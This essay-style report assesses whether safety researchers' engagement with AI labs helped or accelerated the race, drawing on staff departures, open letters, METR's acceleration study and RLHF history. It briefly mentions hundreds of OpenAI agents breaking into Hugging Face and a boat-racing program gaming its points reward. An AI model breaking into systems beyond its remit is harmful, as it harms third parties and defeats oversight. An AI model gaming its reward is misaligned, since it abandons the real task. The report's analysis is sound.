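Jan Leike was the best placed of OpenAI's critics to judge how it treated safety research, because he had helped lead its superalignment team and had dealt with the company's leaders himself. The team never got most of the chips it was promised. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the leaders about priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to do much the same research, so he evidently still believed in doing safety work at a frontier lab.

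Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He was predicting how the company would behave, though forecasting was a large part of his job. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for human-level AI, left that October after six years. He wrote that neither the world nor any lab was ready, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also wanted to publish more freely and be less biased.

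### How OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms

Kokotajlo could speak openly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

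Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, some of them signed by Altman. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI had released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company and said it would not cancel their equity. In July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

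Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this kind of pressure has a remarkable record for the modest effort behind it. He says many employees want to do the right thing, and labs fear that staff who decide they work for the bad guys will leave or put off recruits. OpenAI's clause was an ideal target because it threatened every employee's own savings. OpenAI also gave up nothing a competitor could use, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a lab will sacrifice a launch, though it did make later testimony easier to get.

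On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts;
- let staff criticise the company openly;
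- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

California's Senate Bill 53 has since made part of this compulsory. Large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and may not punish them for reporting catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities. The law doesn't give the same protection to staff who go to a newspaper.

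### Departures from Anthropic

Few people left Anthropic in protest before 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in February of that year, had led its Safeguards Research Team. Landymore, a reporter at Futurism, writes that he had also worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he was well placed to judge the company's protections. In his resignation letter, quoted by Global News, he described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But he gave no example that would let outsiders connect this complaint to a decision, and his fears for the world went well beyond AI.

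Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

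Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that competitive pressure would lead it to cut corners later (reported in Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). His first statement deserves some weight because a critic has little reason to volunteer a fact that helps the company. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and a pretraining researcher probably doesn't see most release decisions.

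Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train Claude to operate computers, went on to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer sure the company's existence did the world good. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

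He also mentions that Anthropic reversed a decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company doesn't store what its business customers send to a model. He counts this as a smaller example of a safety policy giving way to competition. Yet he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for hosting outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety.

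Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their lab is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and will need a very strong argument before they risk its position. Their belief also depends on the other labs being worse, which gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of those labs. He writes that he didn't realize how much he had reasoned this way himself until he left. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

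In the racing model, such distrust adds to the enmity between teams. If the runner-up's staff convinced themselves to feel twice as much enmity, they could halve the level of safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead, even with no change in the technology. Two former employees can't establish how common such distrust is, but they describe a way for labs to absorb reforms even when the people involved are sincere.

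### People who agree with the critics and stay

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had defended scaling policies in 2023, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. He thought researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

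Both men were describing the shortcomings of work they are responsible for, so they are believable on the state of the science. They are less helpful on why anyone should stay. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. As Stanciuc reads it, Coxon no longer found this reasoning good enough to stay, while Hubinger did.

Some people join because the work they want to do exists only at a lab. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, which nobody could do from outside. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, rejects such reasons. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses Anthropic's engineers of building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction and having no interest in stopping. The best answer to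 him would be a list of decisions that worried employees had changed. That list would include OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Hubinger and Marks offered no examples of their own.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who had been trying to change its policy from within. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were worried about new designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would prevent this, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

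*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking model designs to an outside researcher. Its security staff examined their personal phones, and a week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny leaking anything, and so does the outside researcher.

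Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, since each of the three heard a different one. The discrepancy is suspicious but not conclusive, because a company with a real leak might not want to explain what had leaked. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the three that keeping models' reasoning readable needs a commitment from the whole industry. But Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, fear of dismissal may keep staff as quiet as the old exit agreements kept former employees.

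### "Pacing the Frontier"

Wang had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

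Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted Washington's help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Labs could endorse this without giving up much, since it would restrict nobody until a government used the tools.

Many more people signed than the thirteen who did in 2024, but signing took less courage when the chief executive had signed too. A letter from earlier in 2026 was a better test of whether staff would defy their managers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand people urged Google and OpenAI to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon.

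*Pacing the Frontier* shows that people with serious worries about AI now hold some of the most senior jobs at the labs, which is a success for engagement. It also shows that they don't think those jobs give them enough power. They turned to the government because they think no lab can slow down alone, as abolitionists had been telling them.

Coxon is very unlikely to have converted Amodei and Altman. Both called for pacing within days of his post, but Amodei had signed the letter in July, and Axios reported that Altman was already talking about a need to slow down. Coxon may have affected their timing, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after he resigned. His resignation, the most widely read in the industry's history, came within two weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had shocked him. OpenAI had allowed METR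 only a limited inquiry, but it still helped prompt him to resign.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of lab staff on whether safety teams change decisions. The nearest substitute is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in general. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. These figures don't show what people inside the labs think now, or whether Marks is right about senior staff.

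Reporters write about researchers who resign, but rarely about those who persuade a manager to postpone a launch and stay in their jobs. Pay also keeps people at the labs. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, though in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

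People who leave have reasons to be biased too, since anyone who has given up a well-paid job would like to believe that it was necessary. Zarkesh's doubts grew during three months of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety advocates and journalists, who share opinions with one another just as Anthropic's employees do. The most reliable statements are those that go against the speaker's own position, as when Hubinger admitted that there is no plan and Coxon admitted that he had seen no corners cut.

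### A participant looks back at the plan of 2024

One participant has reviewed the whole strategy. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is an essay in three parts, posted in April on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its writer, who counts METR's 2023 proposal for scaling policies as partly their own work, describes a plan with three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary if-then commitments and agreed red lines. Getting far enough ahead in the race to have months to spare was a distant second choice.
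2. Build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and keep it under control with whatever methods worked at that level.
3. Use the AI's labour to solve the remaining technical and political problems. People put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise.

The writer thinks the safety community largely carried out this plan by investing heavily in Anthropic, building up model testing and working on the alignment of existing systems. A reader replied that the plan belonged to the circle around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had been trying to keep different plans going.

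*Have we already lost? Part 2* (2026) covers what went wrong. The writer now thinks voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold, a judgment that carries more weight than it would from MIRI because the writer had helped to promote them. Most companies that followed Anthropic wrote looser policies, Anthropic loosened its own, and xAI may already have broken its policy. Ambitious research programmes, such as attempts to work out how networks compute their answers, had mostly not succeeded. The American government had become hostile to AI safety, and progress was so fast that the writer couldn't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

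The writer also estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or its staff reason in the way Zarkesh describes, fewer qualified people outside the company will be able to point this out. One commenter called this an exaggeration, since plenty of safety organisations are independent of Anthropic. Another said technical researchers gravitate to the labs because most of the worrying behaviour appears only in large models and the labs don't publish everything they find.

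*Have we already lost? Part 3* (2026) also reports that some things had gone better than its writer expected. Most lab safety teams and government testing institutes had survived, and many had grown. Improvised alignment methods had kept working on more capable models than some people had thought possible. That last point looks weaker now. The writer was reassured that no AI systems were coherently pursuing goals of their own, but three months later hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

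Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI, and the writer thought it more likely to gain and keep a lead. Relying on such a lead was the second choice in 2024, and it works only if the company is willing to give up some of that lead for safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to persuade his colleagues to risk falling behind, though he considers the delay to Anthropic's next model a real sacrifice.

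## Whether engagement sped up the race

People who feared AI helped found, fund and staff the companies now racing to build it. Some abolitionists therefore accuse reformers of causing harm as well as failing to prevent it, by adding companies to the race and improving their products.

The charge that engagement sped up the race applies more to some kinds of engagement than others. Founding a lab or inventing a technique that makes its models more useful could plausibly speed up AI, but it is hard to see how trying jailbreaks on a finished model for UK AISI would.

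### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. He and Hassabis found their first large investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype and shared MIRI's worries, also invested.

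Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed in 2022 that DeepMind's founders had wanted to gather the best researchers in one lab under careful leaders, so that nobody would need to hurry. Hassabis has spoken of pausing near superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could study the system. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board, but Google never published a list of the members. DeepMind later spent years asking for more independence and didn't get it.

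The hope that a single careful developer would lead lasted less than two years after the sale. In a May 2015 email, made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A year later it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. Alexander thinks OpenAI's creation probably started the race with DeepMind, and this seems right. In the racing model, adding a team usually reduces safety, even if the team has good intentions.

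Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant is weaker evidence for the charge. In its published reasons, the grant-maker said it expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money. The $30 million, spread over three years, was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it raised in donations, but only 3 per cent of Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI's founders had also announced pledges of $1 billion at the start, so OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant. The endorsement may have mattered more, because it marked OpenAI as a respectable place for worried researchers to work. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and the directors' failure to remove Altman two years later showed how little influence a board seat gave.

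Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had led research there, including work on GPT-3, and he and his colleagues wanted a lab that put safety first. They believed they had to build frontier models to study them properly. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. Alexander points out that most of the $580 million raised in 2022 came from people in or near the safety movement who believed the pitch.

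Anthropic held back at first. It trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the boom, so one careful lab evidently had little power to slow the others. But by 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, which was far from what many of its early backers had meant to fund.

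Alexander argued for staying on good terms with these labs, while accepting that they might build superintelligence sooner. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those that could be shamed and hand the lead to companies that cared less. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might matter more than who built it. So his argument works only if the careful labs bring the date forward by a little and are much more careful than the others.

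### Training on human feedback

Safety researchers also contributed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique they developed because people find it very hard to write down what they want from a machine. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

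In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using people's judgments instead of a written formula. The team showed people pairs of short video clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do one after about 900 such choices. The researchers hoped to build on this method to supervise AI on tasks too complicated for anyone to specify.

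For a language model, the method usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many requests, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is taken to be 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ), where e is about 2.718. An answer that scores 3 should therefore beat one that scores 1 about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit people's actual choices as well as possible.
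3. The model answers new requests, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour, since otherwise it may find strange text that the reward model overrates.

The same method turned out to be commercially valuable. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same method, reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and Microsoft soon invested billions more. Critics conclude that safety research created the product that set off the boom.

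Christiano defended the work on RLHF in January 2023. He saw it as the simplest reasonable starting point for alignment research, and thought people needed to try it before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved. He also argued that imitation and other simple fixes would have made models almost as useful, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He thought holding it back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then faced a more sudden jump.

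Google's LaMDA, a fluent chatbot announced in 2021, is good evidence for part of this defence. Google tuned it on people's ratings without reinforcement learning, so a usable chatbot was coming with or without RLHF. But Google did not release LaMDA to the public, and a clumsier ChatGPT built without RLHF might not have pushed Google to move faster. RLHF research probably brought the boom forward, though it is hard to believe it did so by many years, since several companies already had most of the necessary technology.

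### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best source on how fast a lab is moving now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Founding dates and product launches give little idea of this. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal polls and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

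In return, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Its conclusions depended heavily on that material, and METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models.

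The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score per model. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it had seen, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was now roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

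Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. If only released models are counted, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

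### Why Anthropic sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but its growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. According to Infobae, METR's rough guess is that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Taken literally, that means other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old one. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

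For now AI mostly assists researchers rather than replacing them. Researchers using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was similarly sceptical of an earlier poll about Mythos Preview, because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

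Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the lab would not be 12 times faster. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of a project twelvefold and the other 45 per cent is spent waiting for training runs to finish, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

METR also lists reasons it might be wrong. It could be overstating the acceleration because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be understating the acceleration because some growth rates have risen again recently, or because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice.

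The choice of starting date also matters a lot. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives figures that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April. If the trend changes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio close to METR's. If it changes at Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, growth more than quadruples. A ratio that depends so much on one or two models deserves little trust. METR had the advantage of six more months of data.

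METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would slow Anthropic in the next twelve months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted much of the detail.

### A threshold crossed in a prospectus

The measurements also bear on the AI research threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company meets if automation doubles its pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the researchers on both sides leaned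 towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, but did not say which models or how much they would speed up that progress. Counting expectations is sensible, because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, which is worrying for anyone relying on if-then commitments. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

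Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives his full reply. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

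The second reason is fair, since a detailed account of what works would help every competitor. Withholding that account also protects Anthropic's business and leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the company is right about its own speed. Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower industry while METR was still collecting this data. Even if the later delay to pretraining stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old pace would still produce about 1.7 years' worth of progress.

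### Trends across the industry

Other measures show an earlier acceleration, and not only at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, including Epoch's Capabilities Index. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

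One of the three was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* shows the horizon doubling about every three and a half months from early 2024, down from every seven months before that. This raised its yearly growth from roughly threefold to roughly tenfold.

The fourth measure in the Epoch AI study, based on a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and labs have trained their models hardest, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Training for reasoning models also relies heavily on such automatic checks, so RLHF is a poor explanation for the acceleration of 2024, even though some of its engineering carried over.

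### What would tie the speed to engagement

These trends show that engagement did not stop the race, which is awkward for reformers who hoped to buy time, but they don't show that engagement caused the acceleration. The measured changes came in 2024 and late 2025, years after OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. That delay alone doesn't rule out that the reformers contributed, since a company may need years to turn money and talent into better models.

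Chips, capital and competition could explain much of the race's speed. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year since around 2010, before OpenAI existed. Google and Facebook already had large AI research groups when OpenAI opened. In 2017, Google researchers with no particular interest in catastrophic risk published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

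But these causes are partly connected to engagement. Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it had results to show, and Google moved faster once ChatGPT threatened its search business. Even if capital drove the race, part of what attracted that capital was a lab founded in the name of safety.

Company records could help settle this. Google's internal plans from before and after November 2022 would show how much ChatGPT changed its budget and release dates, and Microsoft's would show whether it had a comparable project to fund without OpenAI. A court has already made OpenAI's early emails public, and they have explained more about its founding than trend lines have.

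Repeating METR's study at other labs would also help. If Google and xAI sped up as much as Anthropic after October 2025, the cause is probably something all the labs share, such as better coding agents. If Anthropic sped up far more, that would strengthen the case that a lab founded by safety researchers is driving the pace. METR's staff have already seen Anthropic's records crediting progress to particular employees. Comparing those records with why each person joined would give a rough estimate of how much of the company's capability came from people who joined to make AI safe.

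## What would have happened without engagement

The benefits reformers claim are as hard to trace as their effect on the race. When a lab installs a filter or postpones a launch, engagement deserves credit only if the lab would have done less without it. Nobody can rerun the decade without the safety researchers, so every estimate of the difference relies on some substitute for observing what would have happened.

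### Why credit is hard to assign

Labs have commercial reasons to make their products safer. For example, the security that keeps terrorists away from a model's weights also keeps competitors away. Lawsuits are another reason. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death, and within about a week the company announced parental controls. The threat to its reputation and finances is enough to explain the announcement.

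Customer demand explains less about filters against biological weapons. Hardly any customers ask for these filters, and some biologists find that they block legitimate questions, so engagement is more likely to have made a difference here.

Several people often push for the same change at once. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign them, Kelsey Piper published them, and employees learned that their own savings were at risk. If Kokotajlo had signed, another departing employee might have refused a month later, or the story might never have come out.

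### Replaceability

When someone turns down a job at a lab, the lab usually hires the next candidate, who does much of the same work. Suppose a safety researcher would find ten serious flaws a year and the next candidate would find eight. If the researcher takes the job, the lab finds only two more flaws a year. But the next candidate may then go to UK AISI and find five flaws there, which raises the total gain to seven. The researcher's net contribution is this gain minus whatever they would have achieved in another job.

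Lab employees sometimes excuse their work on capabilities with the same reasoning, that someone else would do it if they quit. This excuse is weaker for the best researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million each, which suggests it didn't think the next candidates were nearly as good. The excuse also fails when many people act together. OpenAI could have replaced any one of the 700 employees who threatened to leave in November 2023, but not all of them.

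The replacement may also have different values. An equally skilled safety researcher who is less willing to object would run the same tests but might keep quiet about a bad result. The difference would appear only in the few decisions where someone had to object.

Whole labs are partly replaceable as well. Without Anthropic, some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or helped it build better models sooner. Anthropic's founding therefore contributed no more to safety than the lab's own safety work, unless its example also changed other labs.

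### Comparing labs

One way to estimate the effect of engagement is to compare labs that have had a lot of contact with the safety community to those that have had little. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with weapons filters and a long report on its tests. Seven weeks later, xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as the best model in the world, but did not publish a safety report on it until August.

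Anthropic might have built its filters even without contact with safety researchers. Its founders wanted a careful lab from the start, and the values that led to the filters also attracted safety researchers to the company. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem among the signatories of the White House commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45 per cent, though both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off. Wang's team suspects the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

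A founder's fears about AI don't guarantee good safety practices either. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI. He signed the 2023 pause letter and took on Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Yet xAI got an F in the July 2026 safety index. At Anthropic, people who share those fears run most of the company, which seems to matter more than having one as founder and another as adviser.

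Meta and DeepSeek are even worse comparisons. Both have let anyone download some of their leading models, and a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on copies running elsewhere. DeepSeek also operates under Chinese law and has had little involvement with the summits and institutes through which Western labs made their promises.

The movement of policies and researchers between labs distorts the comparison further. Other companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy, which reformers would count as a success, but this narrowed the gap between those companies and Anthropic. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic widened the gap without adding a safety researcher to the industry.

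### Before and after

Comparing a lab's behaviour before and after it hears from outside testers avoids some of these problems, particularly if the lab responds quickly. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from the American testing centre. It probably would have found them eventually, but the centre's report is likely why it fixed them when it did.

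The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks also had a visible effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in the first ten days of February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the tenth. They are unlikely to have chosen the same ten days by chance, so this is good evidence that the Seoul promise affected when they published. It is weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing, and it doesn't show that they changed how they developed models.

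Over longer periods, too much else changes. OpenAI was more willing to delay work in August 2026 than in May 2024, but by then it had much stronger models, faced new laws and had to explain an attack by its own agents. Safety staff may have made it readier to respond to the attack, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their influence from the attack's.

### Asking the people who decided

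Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, believes that the company's models would be less resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks without something very like its scaling policy. His claim is more convincing because he explains how the policy helped. The filters against jailbreaks needed work from many departments with other priorities, and from partners who sell Claude on their own platforms. The company also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. Because the policy made resistance to jailbreaks a declared company goal, the officer in charge could keep pressing everyone involved. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, only some teams would have cared, and the models would have stayed easy to trick.

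He also admits that he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention from duller security work. Those admissions make him more believable, but he helped devise such policies and has close ties to the company, so a manager who had wanted to launch without the filters would be a better witness.

Even honest witnesses misremember what they would have done. Labs could reduce this problem by asking managers to write down their launch plans before the safety team reports. How often the final decisions differed from those plans would be a rough measure of the team's influence. No lab seems to have published such a record.

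### How voluntary frameworks became law

The strongest claim for engagement comes from Williams and Freund, who say that the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Researchers can check such a claim by process tracing, which means following a decision through its documents, dates and participants. An idea must exist before the law it inspired, but that alone is weak evidence, because many ideas that had no influence also existed beforehand. Stronger evidence would be hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as an unusual phrase in both texts or records showing that the drafters consulted the people who had the idea.

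In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, announced SB 294, which would have required labs to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to signs of danger. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, credits the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, with advising on the bill, and quotes the center's founder, Paul Christiano, in support.

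The claim that labs went first and legislators followed does not fit the dates well. *Time* reported on SB 294 on 13 September, six days before Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect and thirteen days before METR published its proposal. The bill was only a statement of intent and could not pass that year, but it existed before any lab had published such a policy. METR's proposal cited Wiener's press release and a speech by Britain's technology secretary. The same small group was advising labs and politicians at the same time, so it contributed something to the laws whether or not the labs did.

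METR's more modest forecast, that labs would try out methods for later regulation, better describes the period that followed. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it wanted its approach to be "exportable", and by then the Seoul signatories had promised to write their own frameworks.

The state laws also trace back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Wiener told KQED, in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, that his 2024 bill, SB 1047, drew heavily on the order. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 1047 and all three later state laws use the same figure. But the order itself built on promises companies had made to the White House in July 2023, which were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. Both routes to the state laws therefore include voluntary commitments.

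### Which provisions carried over

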